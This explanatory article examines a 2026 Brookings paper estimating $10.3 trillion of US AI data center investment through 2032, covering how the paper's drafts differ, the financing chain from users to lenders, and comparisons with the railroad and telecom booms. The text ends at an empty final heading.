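# The 2026 Brookings paper on financing the AI buildout, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic will run short of cash in 2027

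## What is the Brookings paper, and which ideas does it rest on?

The AI buildout is the construction of data centers, power supply, networks and chips for training and running AI models. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle drive most of the demand in the United States. These five companies are called hyperscalers because they run computing facilities on a very large scale. Until recently they paid for new facilities mostly with cash from their existing businesses, but their spending has outgrown that cash, and lenders and outside investors are supplying more of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading frontier AI firms (companies whose main business is developing the most advanced AI models), need a great deal of computing capacity and mostly rent it.

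Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates the size of this construction, describes who pays for it, and asks who would bear the losses if demand disappointed. Most press coverage led with the total, $10.3 trillion of US investment over 2025–2032. The paper helps only indirectly in judging whether OpenAI and Anthropic could run short of cash in 2027. It explains who depends on whose payments, but the March draft names no year in which either company would run short, so an answer for 2027 has to come from the companies' own finances.

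### Author, venue and versions

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh is a professor of real estate at Columbia University, where he is also a member of the business school's finance division and co-director of its Paul Milstein Center for Real Estate. In the paper, he looks at a data center much as a property economist looks at an office tower, as a building with a landlord, a tenant, a lease and a large debt, whose value depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying. In a talk on the paper, he compared data center leases to corporate bonds, according to *Data Centers*, a summary of the talk by Markus' Academy.

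The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, runs the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, a twice-yearly conference and the journal that publishes its papers. The editors are Janice Eberly of Northwestern University and Jón Steinsson of the University of California, Berkeley. They introduced the paper in October on *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a Brookings podcast episode in which Aaron Klein, a fellow at the institution, interviewed the author. 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍* includes a Chinese translation of much of that conversation.

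A notice at the front of the September draft says that each Brookings publication represents only its authors' views. The investment estimate is one economist's, and Brookings has not adopted it as an institutional forecast. Some coverage does not make this clear at first. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026), for example, first credits the figure to "a Brookings scenario" and names the professor only in the next paragraph.

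The paper exists in at least three versions, and their numbers differ:

- **March 2026.** The complete draft carries the date March 20. Van Nieuwerburgh had presented the work a day earlier in a Princeton webinar, listed as Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). This draft put the investment at about $8.2 trillion.
- **September 2026.** The conference draft carries the date September 4. The conference took place on September 24 and 25, with this paper on the program for the second day. The total rose to $10.3 trillion.
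- **October 2026.** The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit that circulates economists' work in progress, lists Van Nieuwerburgh's paper as working paper 35865, dated October 5. According to EconoTimes, this version gives nearly $9 trillion.

The estimate rose by about a quarter in under six months, then fell by more than a tenth in one month. EconoTimes found no explanation for the fall in either version. Changes of this size are unsurprising when most of the projects are unbuilt, but they are a reason to treat any single total as approximate and to check which draft a quoted figure comes from.

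### The argument

The first part of the paper is about scale. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that, in economic terms, AI's current phase is better understood as a boom in physical investment than as software, which is how people often describe AI. Advanced models need dense racks of specialized chips, liquid cooling and very large, steady supplies of electricity, which many older data centers cannot provide without extensive refitting. He therefore compares the buildout with canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecom networks, and concludes that it will take a larger share of national output than any of them did.

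The second part is about financing. The companies that use the computers are increasingly separate from the investors who own the buildings, and both are separate from the lenders who put up most of the money for the buildings. Hyperscalers lease sites from developers, form joint ventures with investment funds, and place projects in special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), legal entities set up to own one project and borrow against it. The September draft describes one such deal in detail, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

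In the third part, Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these arrangements move risk around without reducing it. A hyperscaler can report modest debts while the project it has promised to rent carries very heavy ones, and someone reading the hyperscaler's accounts may not see the connection. His March draft lists five risks: reliance on a handful of tenants, hardware that goes out of date, delays in getting power, shortages of chips, and the layered debt itself. He adds that these problems could happen at the same time, because chip designers, cloud companies, AI developers and data center operators all have stakes in one another's success.

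The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, made the same central observation in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin published in January 2026. The bank expected firms to shift from operating cash to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets). It judged the risks to financial stability moderate, and said the boom's survival depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations.

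Van Nieuwerburgh's written conclusion is cautious too. In March he wrote that it would be "premature" to conclude that the sector poses systemic risk of the kind seen in past credit booms, meaning the danger that losses in one industry spread through banks and markets to the whole economy. He thought the useful question was under what conditions the risks could become systemic. Schneider (2026) quotes similar language from the September draft in a Reuters report, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, though the headline is much stronger than the quoted passage. In that passage, the developments "do not imply that financial distress is imminent", but uncertain demand and high debt create "meaningful downside risk" if expectations change.

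He has been blunter in conversation, telling reporters that the opacity of the SPVs was "somewhat reminiscent" of the subprime mortgage crisis. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, quotes him predicting that "sooner or later" there will be oversupply and a collapse in prices, as in every real estate cycle. But on the podcast, in the translation by 许, he also weakened the subprime comparison by distinguishing how the deals are funded. The vehicles that failed in that crisis had funded long-term mortgages with short-term borrowing, so they collapsed once investors stopped renewing it. Most of the data center deals he has looked at match long-term debt to long-term assets. He says nobody can yet tell whether a downturn would resemble 2001, when technology shares crashed but the banks stayed sound, or 2008, when the banks themselves were damaged and credit dried up across the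 economy.

The drafts and the interviews are compatible, but they carry different weight. In the interviews, a property economist draws on history to predict an eventual glut, but gives no date. According to the drafts, if revenue, technology or construction disappoints, the financing will make the losses larger and harder to trace.

### Profit, cash and free cash flow

A fast-growing company can need outside money even when its customers pay it more than its running costs. Alder, an invented company, sells computing time. In its first year, customers pay it $100 million, and it spends $60 million on wages, electricity and other running costs. The remaining $40 million is its **operating cash flow**, the cash the business brings in before it buys anything long-lived. Alder also spends $90 million on servers, which is **capital expenditure**, or capex. Subtracting capex from operating cash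 flow gives **free cash flow**, here minus $50 million.

Alder nonetheless reports a profit. Accountants do not charge the whole price of a server against the year of purchase; they spread it over the server's expected life, a practice called depreciation. If Alder's servers last five years, only $18 million of the $90 million counts as a cost in the first year, and the profit is $22 million. In the second year everything doubles: sales, running costs and the order for new servers. Leaving out taxes and interest, the accounts look like this:

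| Alder, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 100 | 200 |
| Running costs | 60 | 120 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 80 |
| Capital expenditure | 90 | 180 |
| Free cash flow | −50 | −100 |
| Depreciation | 18 | 54 |
| Reported profit | 22 | 26 |
| Cash at year end (starting from 70) | 20 | −80 |

A company can't hold minus $80 million in cash, so some time during its second year Alder must borrow, sell new shares or cancel part of its order, even though its sales are doubling and its profit is up. If it can do none of these, it hits what analysts call a cash-flow wall, the point at which a firm's cash, income and committed funding no longer cover the payments it has promised. Alder would hit the wall sooner if its customers paid slowly. Suppose it has billed $50 million of its second-year sales but not yet collected it. Reported profit stays at $26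 million, because a sale counts when Alder delivers the service, but the cash shortfall grows from $80 million to $130 million.

Instead of buying its new servers for $180 million, Alder could rent them on a five-year contract at $50 million a year. If sales double as planned, it ends the second year with $30 million more cash than it had at the start of that year. But the rent is due whatever happens to sales. If sales stay at $100 million and running costs stay at $60 million, Alder loses $10 million a year, uses up its remaining $20 million in two years, and still owes $150 million for the last three years of the contract. Renting spares a company the large payment at the start, but the company can still run out of cash later if growth falls short.

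The hyperscalers are closer to the Alder that buys. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) gives the projected 2026 shortfall for five of the largest cloud companies. For firms of their standing, a gap like that is a reason to borrow and not necessarily a sign of distress, since a company can run negative free cash flow for years as long as someone will fund it.

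OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the Alder that rents, so their capex alone reveals little about their need for cash. Their profit figures also have limits. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The loss is small relative to revenue, but it does not show how much cash came in or went out, or how much Anthropic has promised to pay in later years.

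### Who pays whom

Those promises tie the companies together. In simplified form, money passes along a chain with four links.

Users pay AI firms through monthly subscriptions or charges for each use of a model. AI firms pay hyperscalers under contracts for computing capacity. Hyperscalers pay landlords, which may be developers, infrastructure funds or real estate investment trusts (companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders). Landlords pay lenders, including banks, private credit funds and bondholders. According to Markus' Academy, the landlord usually supplies the building and its power equipment, while the tenant owns the computers inside. If a hyperscaler also owns the building, there is no landlord, and the hyperscaler pays its own bondholders.

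The hyperscalers sit between the landlords and the AI companies because of their credit. A landlord who borrows for decades against a single tenant's rent needs a tenant that lenders trust, and the hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, the upper range of the credit scale. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not support financing on this scale by themselves. He described them as renting a hyperscaler's balance sheet along with its computers when they contract with one.

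Under this arrangement, the hyperscaler takes the first loss. If an AI firm stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes its rent, so the landlord can still pay the lender as long as the hyperscaler can absorb the loss. Landlords also face a risk that doesn't involve a default. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own some of their data centers and lease others, so one with too little work for its machines may move that work into the buildings it owns and give up the leased ones when it can.

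Commitments also get longer along the chain from customers to lenders. A subscriber can usually leave within a month, while the bonds behind Hyperion run until 2049. Lenders are therefore relying on customers who have made no long commitment, and the firms in between bear the risk that those customers leave before the debts are repaid.

The money that AI firms pass on comes from investors as well as users, and those investors include the firms' own suppliers. 第一财经 describes a pattern in which cloud companies buy stakes in model developers, which then buy computing from the same companies or their partners. This matters for 2027 because payments can continue for a time even when users' spending does not cover them, as long as investors keep putting money in.

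The other complication is that some deals now bypass the hyperscalers. In October 2026, three large banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion financing in which a new project company would buy chips and network equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to support the equipment's resale value for the lenders who have first claim on repayment. There is no hyperscaler between Anthropic and those lenders, so a missed payment by Anthropic would directly reduce the project company's income.

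## How is the $10.3 trillion calculated?

The estimate is the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity multiplied by the number of gigawatts that developers will build. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and is used here to measure how much electricity a data center can draw. In the September draft, the cost is $41 billion per GW in 2025 and rises 4% a year. The total covers 183 GW finished by 2032, plus early spending on another 118 GW that will open later. The cost per GW is fairly easy to check against the cost of a single campus, but the number of gigawatts depends on projects that mostly do not exist yet, which is the main reason the total could be wrong by trillions of dollars.

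### The cost of one campus

Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a 200 MW campus for training AI models. Cooling and electrical losses use part of that power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus has 200 MW ÷ 1.2 = 166.7 MW for computing.

He fills the campus with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a tall cabinet of equipment, or rack, that holds 72 AI processors. Each rack draws about 142 kilowatts, while a traditional server rack often drew 5 to 10. Dividing 166.7 megawatts by 142 kilowatts gives about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 processors. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion. He puts all IT equipment at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $0.9 billion for items such as networking and storage. The building costs $2.2 billion, and the substations and grid connections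 cost another $0.4 billion.

| Part of the campus | Cost, 200 MW | Cost per GW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI racks | $4.7 billion | $23 billion | 57% |
| Other IT equipment | $0.9 billion | $5 billion | 11% |
| Building | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

More than half of the campus's price therefore depends on what one supplier charges for racks. If racks became 25% cheaper, the campus would cost about 14% less. A similar saving across the whole buildout would be roughly $1.5 trillion.

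The March draft has the same $8.2 billion campus, but Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the hardware cost differently. He assumed that AI hardware would use 70% of the 200 MW, at $40 million per MW, which also gives $5.6 billion. That draft described the campus as holding about 2,000 racks, while the September version has 1,170, two-fifths fewer, for the same hardware cost. The September calculation is more specific, but the match is weak confirmation because the allowance for other equipment is imprecise enough to cover a sizable difference.

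The newer version also leaves almost no power for other machines, since 1,170 racks at 142 kilowatts use practically all of the 166.7 MW. If storage and networking needed a tenth of the power allotted to computing, the campus would hold about 117 fewer racks and cost roughly $0.5 billion less. The definition of capacity could make a larger difference. The $41 billion is the cost of a gigawatt of total facility power, while a gigawatt of computing load costs about $49 billion on the same assumptions. If some developers announce their projects by computing load, the estimate for those projects is about a sixth too low.

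### From one campus to the total

At 2025 prices, the 183 GW due by 2032 would cost $7.5 trillion. But Van Nieuwerburgh said in the podcast interview (translated by 许) that he assumes the dollar cost per gigawatt rises about 4% a year, from $41 billion in 2025 to about $54 billion in 2032. If developers spread their spending on the 183 GW evenly over the eight years, they would pay an average of $47 billion per GW, or $8.6 trillion in all. The remaining $1.7 trillion of the $10.3 trillion is then the money spent by the end of 2032 on campuses that open later.

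| Step | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 183 GW at 2025 prices | $7.5 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Costs rising 4% a year | $1.1 trillion | $8.6 trillion |
| Spending by 2032 on 118 GW finished later | $1.7 trillion | $10.3 trillion |

The split between the second and third steps depends on the simplifying assumption that spending is the same every year. If spending instead rose steadily to eight times its 2025 level in 2032, rising costs would add about $1.5 trillion and the later campuses $1.3 trillion. Either way, the first step accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total.

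At 2032 costs, the later campuses' 118 GW would come to about $6.4 trillion, so the total includes only a fifth to a quarter of their full cost. That seems reasonable for unfinished projects, since developers pay for land, buildings and grid connections before anyone installs the chips.

The 4% assumption has a large effect on the cost. If spending is spread evenly, the first 183 GW would cost about $1.3 trillion more at 8% a year than at 4%, and $1.1 trillion less at zero.

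The $10.3 trillion leaves out the cost of replacing chips, because the calculation counts the cost of each gigawatt only once, when developers first build it. Chips go out of date much faster than buildings, and a campus that opened in 2025 or 2026 could need new ones before 2032. For the 200 MW campus, replacing all the chips at the original price would add $5.6 billion to an $8.2 billion project. Leaving out replacements makes the $10.3 trillion too low as a measure of what the industry will spend, though it is still a fair measure of what it costs to build the capacity.

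The total averages about $1.29 trillion a year over eight years. The September draft puts the combined capex of the five hyperscalers at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. If those figures roughly match total spending in the first two years, the other six must average about $1.5 trillion a year. The comparison is imperfect because hyperscaler capex includes foreign and non-AI projects and excludes spending by independent developers. Still, to reach $10.3 trillion, spending would have to rise well above its 2026 level and stay there.

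### Why the March total was $8.2 trillion

The March calculation multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion per GW. It didn't include cost increases or spending on projects finished after 2032. The 200 GW was a maximum, since Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that announced and planned developments could add "as much as" that amount to US capacity. The country then had about 50 GW installed and 36 GW under construction.

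The total rose by a quarter from the March figure to $10.3 trillion, mostly because it includes more of the spending and allows for higher prices. Rising costs and the later campuses together add about $2.8 trillion. The increase does not reflect a larger number of finished data centers, since going from 200 to 183 GW takes about $0.7 trillion off the March figure.

### The share of GDP

The 3.63% is average annual investment divided by average annual GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The March draft spread $8.2 trillion over eight years, assumed that GDP would grow 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and arrived at a ratio of 2.8%. Those figures imply that it used a GDP of about $30.7 trillion for 2025.

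With 4% annual growth from that starting point, GDP averages about $35.4 trillion over 2025–2032. Dividing $1.29 trillion by $35.4 trillion gives 3.6%, which matches the September figure. Van Nieuwerburgh gave two alternatives on the podcast. With 5% growth (3% inflation plus 2% real growth), the share is about 3.5%. If AI raised real growth to as much as 4%, he said, the share would fall only to about 3%. With the same 3% inflation, simple division gives closer to 3.3% for that case, so his figure is a rough estimate.

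He concluded that changing growth by one percentage point has little effect on the share, and the arithmetic supports this. Changing the investment total has more effect. With the October working paper's total of nearly $9 trillion over the same years, and the same 4% growth, the share would be about 3.2% of GDP. Revising the total therefore changed the share by about as much as the difference between ordinary growth and an economic boom would.

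The March draft's share of 2.8% was also slightly low by its own assumptions. The draft divided the cost of the 200 GW by eight years, but the capacity was due over seven (2026–2032). Dividing by seven would have given a share of about 3.1%.

The paper uses the 3.63% ratio to compare the buildout's scale with that of railroads and other past booms. It shouldn't be read as AI's contribution to GDP, because investment includes the full price of the racks, while GDP leaves out the value of imported goods, and manufacturers abroad make many of the chips.

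### How much of the pipeline will developers build?

The September model assumes that companies will never build many of the data centers they announce. It covers a pipeline of about 527 GW, according to figures in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects 182.8 GW of that, about 35%, to be running by 2032 and another 117.2 GW to follow later (the draft's introduction gives 118 GW). He assumes developers will never complete the other 226.9 GW, or 43% of the pipeline.

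That may still be too high. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) covers a separate estimate, based on thousands of planned facilities, that developers may build about 35% of announced capacity in total. For the same 527 GW, that would be about 184 GW, almost exactly what Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032, but nothing more would be built afterward. Without the spending on later campuses, the total would be between $8.6 trillion and $9 trillion.

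Many planned data centers are never built, partly because developers file duplicate applications. Developers in Texas have asked the grid for more than five times as much power as the state now has, according to EconoTimes, partly because they apply at several sites before choosing one. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, finds the same practice across regions. The March estimate of 200 GW came from a map of projects by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, rather than directly from these requests. The map combines commercial listings with data on power lines and fiber networks, so it should have fewer duplicates than a queue of grid requests, although a campus could still appear twice if its developer publicizes two possible sites.

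Delays affect the spending estimate less than cancellations do. Cancelling a campus removes its whole cost, whereas one that slips from 2032 to 2034 still requires much of its spending before the end of 2032. But delays are common. Goldman Sachs found that, historically, only about 72% of data centers due to open within the next four quarters opened on time, and it expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on schedule.

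Many developers' lack of experience is another reason for caution. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, examined the 100 largest US projects and found that 52 of them, totaling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data center. The typical large project is now 8.7 times the size of anything its developer has delivered before, up from 2.1 times in 2015. Developers other than hyperscalers account for most of the new capacity in the pipeline, and they take an average of 8.4 years from early planning to completion, compared with 5.3 for hyperscalers. At that pace, a project they started planning in 2026 would open in 2034 or 2035.

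Forecasts from the second half of 2026 differ widely:

| Forecast of US additions | Period | GW added | GW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, base case | 2031–2035 | 76 | 15 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft | 2025–2032 | 183 | 23 |
| Rystad Energy | 2027–2030 | 121 | 30 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2027–2028 | 96 | 48 |

The forecasts cover different periods, so their yearly averages are only roughly comparable. BloombergNEF's forecast is clearly the lowest, with a national total of 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. If the country had 50 GW at the start of 2026, as in the March draft, the total on Van Nieuwerburgh's path would exceed 194 GW before 2033.

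Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) is closer to his view. Rystad, another energy research firm, expects developers to complete 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030. Its numbers imply that they will complete about two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2027–2028 but only a quarter of that planned for 2029–2030. The US would then need only another 62 GW in the other four years of Van Nieuwerburgh's window to reach 183 GW.

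The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) count 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the firm's top 20 states, about three-quarters of it already under construction. Their model projects 62.2 GW nationwide for 2028, but developers have not started building most of it. Goldman Sachs puts the usual construction time at 18 to 24 months after permitting, so the 2027 figure is more reliable than the 2028 one.

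BloombergNEF's forecast is low, but in July 2026 the firm raised its 2030 figure by 52% from its December 2025 estimate, mainly because the announced pipeline had grown by 101 GW. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes the firm admitting that it had underestimated capacity in 2025. BloombergNEF also made an estimate from expected sales of AI chips, which gave 207 GW of US additions over 2023–2033, 63 GW more than its base case. It treats that number as an upper bound because energy constraints would stop developers from building all of it.

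In *Powering AI*, McKinsey considers an oversupply of data centers unlikely and thinks the greater near-term risk for power companies is building too little. This supports the view that a finished campus would find tenants. But it does not make 183 GW by 2032 more likely, because a power shortage would limit how many data centers are completed.

The 183 GW figure is a defensible central estimate, but informed forecasts range from little more than half that to well above it.

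### Cost per watt and cost per computation

Aaron Klein raised a different objection on the podcast, asking Van Nieuwerburgh why a data center's price would keep rising when computing gets cheaper every few years. The model bases its estimate on megawatts, not on the amount of computing done. A 2032 rack may do far more computing per watt than a 2025 rack and still cost more per watt. Cheaper computing lowers the estimate only if it leads developers to build fewer megawatts.

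Van Nieuwerburgh argues that it will not, because of the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. AI developers would train larger models, and users would ask more questions. He repeated a data center developer's remark that the line of waiting uses is 12 miles long.

The assumption is demanding. If racks in 2032 do ten times as much computing per watt as those of 2025, customers would have to give each new gigawatt ten times as much work to keep it as busy as one in 2025, and in the model, developers add 183 new gigawatts.

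Other researchers also expect a strong rebound. A Columbia Business School briefing estimates that better hardware, cooling and models could cut data centers' energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, but that this is unlikely to fully offset the growth in demand. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise expects cheaper training and use of models to open up new applications and lead to more construction. Both are forecasts, and the developer in Van Nieuwerburgh's anecdote makes a living building data centers.

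The record so far is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Hyperscaler capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $800 billion in 2026, according to the September draft, while chips became much more efficient. But AI models also became far more useful over those years, and investors far more willing to pay for them, so the whole increase can't be attributed to cheaper computing. If the rebound is weaker than expected, companies could build fewer gigawatts than projected even if the estimate of $41 billion per GW is correct.

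### Other estimates of total spending

Few published totals cover the same things as the $10.3 trillion. Goldman Sachs has a baseline of roughly $7.6 trillion for 2026–2031. That is about $1.27 trillion a year, almost the same as Van Nieuwerburgh's average, but if Goldman's figure is worldwide, its US portion is well below his. Goldman says several assumptions could change its total, including how long chips last, which kinds of chips buyers choose, how complex data centers become and how long physical bottlenecks persist. How long chips last affects replacement costs, which Van Nieuwerburgh leaves out.

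The March draft cited two older industry estimates to support its own. McKinsey's 2025 report *The Cost of Compute* put the worldwide cost of expanding data centers at about $7 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States alone to spend more than that, although over a longer period. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that meeting the hyperscalers' additional computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028. The five companies' capex for 2025 and 2026 already comes to more than $1.2 trillion, so that estimate looks low unless spending stops growing after 2026.

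A Federal Reserve paper may offer a better check on the early years. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas and four colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual planned and ongoing projects to estimate national investment in real time. These estimates can show whether the buildout is following Van Nieuwerburgh's projected path, but they don't provide an independent total for 2032.

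The estimate depends heavily on how much capacity is added. A straight line between BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2030 and 2035 gives about 148 GW in 2032, 98 GW more than the 50 GW in the March draft. At the paper's cost per gigawatt, in 2025 prices, adding 98 GW would cost about $4 trillion, compared with $7.5 trillion for 183 GW.

The SemiAnalysis forecast gives the opposite result, a strangely high one. Its 96 GW in 2027 and 2028 would cost about $4.4 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices for those years, or $2.2 trillion a year. The five hyperscalers together are spending a little over $800 billion in 2026. The forecast may be too high, or $41 billion may be too much for an average gigawatt. That is the price for a campus full of the most advanced AI racks, and not every data center will be full of them. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for only somewhat more than half of US data center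 capacity. If a quarter of the new gigawatts needed half as much IT spending as the model campus, the $10.3 trillion would fall by about $0.9 trillion.

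## Is the AI buildout larger than the railroad, highway and telecom booms?

The AI investment Van Nieuwerburgh projects is larger, as a yearly share of GDP, than any of the five earlier US infrastructure booms he compares it with, but most of it is still to come. Spending so far has passed the telecom boom on most measures. Whether it has passed the railroad boom depends on what one counts.

The table gives average annual investment as a share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh listed the later set of historical figures on the podcast, as translated by 许. The second decimal for railroads and telecom comes from EconoTimes.

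| Boom | September 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI (2025–2032, projected) | 3.63% | 2.8% |
| Railroads | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% (1950s) | 1.6% (1956–1973) |
| Telecom and fiber (1996–2003) | 1.10% | 0.8% |
| Canals | 0.66% | not included |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) |

### How firm are the historical figures?

The estimates of the past booms' size changed a good deal between March and September. The estimate for electrification fell by more than half, and the one for highways fell by almost a third. Telecom's rose by more than a third, although both versions cover the same years and the records are fairly recent. Electrification ranked above telecom in March but below the canals by September. Different definitions probably explain much of this, since economists have to choose what counts as investment in electricity or highways.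 The estimates for these smaller booms are good enough to show that they were well below the AI projection, but not to rank them against one another.

The railroad figure changed least between the two drafts. AI comes first in both, but its lead over railroads grew from 17% to 62%, mostly because the AI estimate rose. With the October working paper's lower total, about 3.2% of GDP, the lead would be 43%. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that AI was 50% larger, which is a reasonable round number for a margin this uncertain.

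On the podcast, he cautioned that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis and that some of the periods are very distant. He also said the railroad data leave out locomotives and cars, so they may be too low, and that railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some individual years.

Those peak years matter because AI's average covers eight years, while the railroads' covers 21 and is pulled down by slow years. An eight-year window around the busiest period of railroad construction would give a figure higher than 2.24%, possibly much higher. An online forum commenter, tripletao, quotes a College of William & Mary working paper that puts railroad investment at about 2.5% of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.93% in the 1850s. AI's average would be only about a quarter higher than the 1850s figure. The same paper gives 4.31% for 1848–1854, but it is unclear from the quote whether this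 is an annual average. If it is, a seven-year railroad boom was larger than the projected AI boom.

Comparing peak years does not settle the question either. Suppose AI spending matches the five hyperscalers' capex of about $400 billion in 2025 and $800 billion in 2026, then rises by a constant amount each year, bringing the total for 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion. Spending in 2032 would be about $2 trillion, or 5% of that year's GDP. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that railroad spending peaked at 6.0% of GDP in 1870, highway spending at 2.0% and telecom spending at 1.2%. AI's peak would be lower than the railroads' on his numbers, but close to it on Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of "above 4%" for the railroads.

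The March draft's 2.4% figure for the railroads was an average, and their peak years were well above 2.8%. Columbia Business School's publicity for the paper mistakenly describes the draft's 2.8% average for AI as larger than the railroad boom at its peak.

### What do the figures include?

Leaving locomotives out of the railroad figure distorts the comparison considerably, because the AI figure includes the equivalent equipment. Computers and related equipment make up about 68% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model AI campus. Without them, AI investment would average about 1.2% of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad figure.

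Another way to compare them is to add the trains to railroad spending instead of removing the computers from AI spending. Railroads would match AI only if rolling stock cost 62% as much as everything else the railroads built. It probably cost less than that, so including it would narrow AI's lead but not eliminate it. Highways raise the same issue, since construction spending excludes the cars and trucks that make a road useful.

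The ranking also depends on how long each boom lasts. Railroad investment of 2.24% of GDP a year for 21 years adds up to 47% of one year's GDP. AI investment of 3.63% a year for eight years adds up to 29%, and telecom investment of 1.1% a year adds up to 9%. The railroads therefore took more of the economy's resources in total, though more slowly. AI could still catch up if construction continues at this pace after 2032.

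A large part of the AI money will also pay for imports. Furman (2026) assumes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that companies import about 90% of the additional computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction. If about 90% of the IT equipment and 10% of everything else in the model campus came from abroad, imports would make up roughly 65% of its cost. Spending on American goods and labor would then average only about 1.3% of GDP a year. The railroad figure should also be reduced, though probably by less, because railroads bought some of their rails from Britain.

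The full 3.63% is the right figure for judging the strain on lenders and investors, because companies have to raise the whole price of a rack wherever it was made. The domestic share is better for judging how a sudden stop would affect American output and jobs. Using the Federal Reserve's large economic model, Furman calculates that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

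### How large is the boom so far?

Whether the AI buildout is larger than the earlier booms depends on which spending is counted. Furman estimates that companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data center construction, computers and communications equipment. That is more than twice the telecom average and slightly above the railroads', but it includes many computers that businesses would have bought without AI. Furman's narrower estimate, which counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend, is 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, on course for 1.6% by the end of the year. This is a little above the telecom boom and well below the railroads.

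The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method, adding above-trend spending on computers to data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. Subtracting a trend seems the better way to isolate AI spending, although the result depends on how fast computer purchases would have grown without AI. The historical figures in the table don't appear to have had a trend removed, so the 2.5% may be closer to them in method even though it is a worse measure of AI spending.

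*Financing the AI boom*, the January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Van Nieuwerburgh. It found that the rise in AI investment was not particularly large by historical standards. BIS economists measured how much investment increased during each boom, with AI data only up to mid-2025. The increase in AI investment was about 1% of GDP, similar to the increase during the US shale boom of the 2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. The increases during Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large.

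Part of that assessment is already out of date. The bulletin cited forecasts that would take data center spending to between 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP within five years. Furman's above-trend measure, which is somewhat broader, reached the top of that range in less than a year. The comparison with other countries holds up better. Even if AI investment reached 5% of GDP in 2032, the increase would not clearly exceed the increases in Japan and Australia. The AI buildout may therefore become the largest infrastructure boom in US history and still be no larger than past investment booms in other countries.

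The BIS has since described the buildout in stronger terms. According to Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026), the bank's annual report in June showed AI dwarfing the railways and the internet. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper from July, makes the weaker claim that AI is among the largest technology-driven booms in US history, which fits the spending to date better than "dwarfing" does.

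AI stands out more clearly for its speed. A chart from the fund manager Vanguard compares the change in investment as a share of GDP since the start of the AI buildout with the change over the same stretch of four earlier cycles. AI investment rose by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP within four years, generally faster than in the earlier cycles. Faster growth gives companies less time to learn whether customers will pay for one group of data centers before committing to the next.

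### How did the railroad and telecom booms end?

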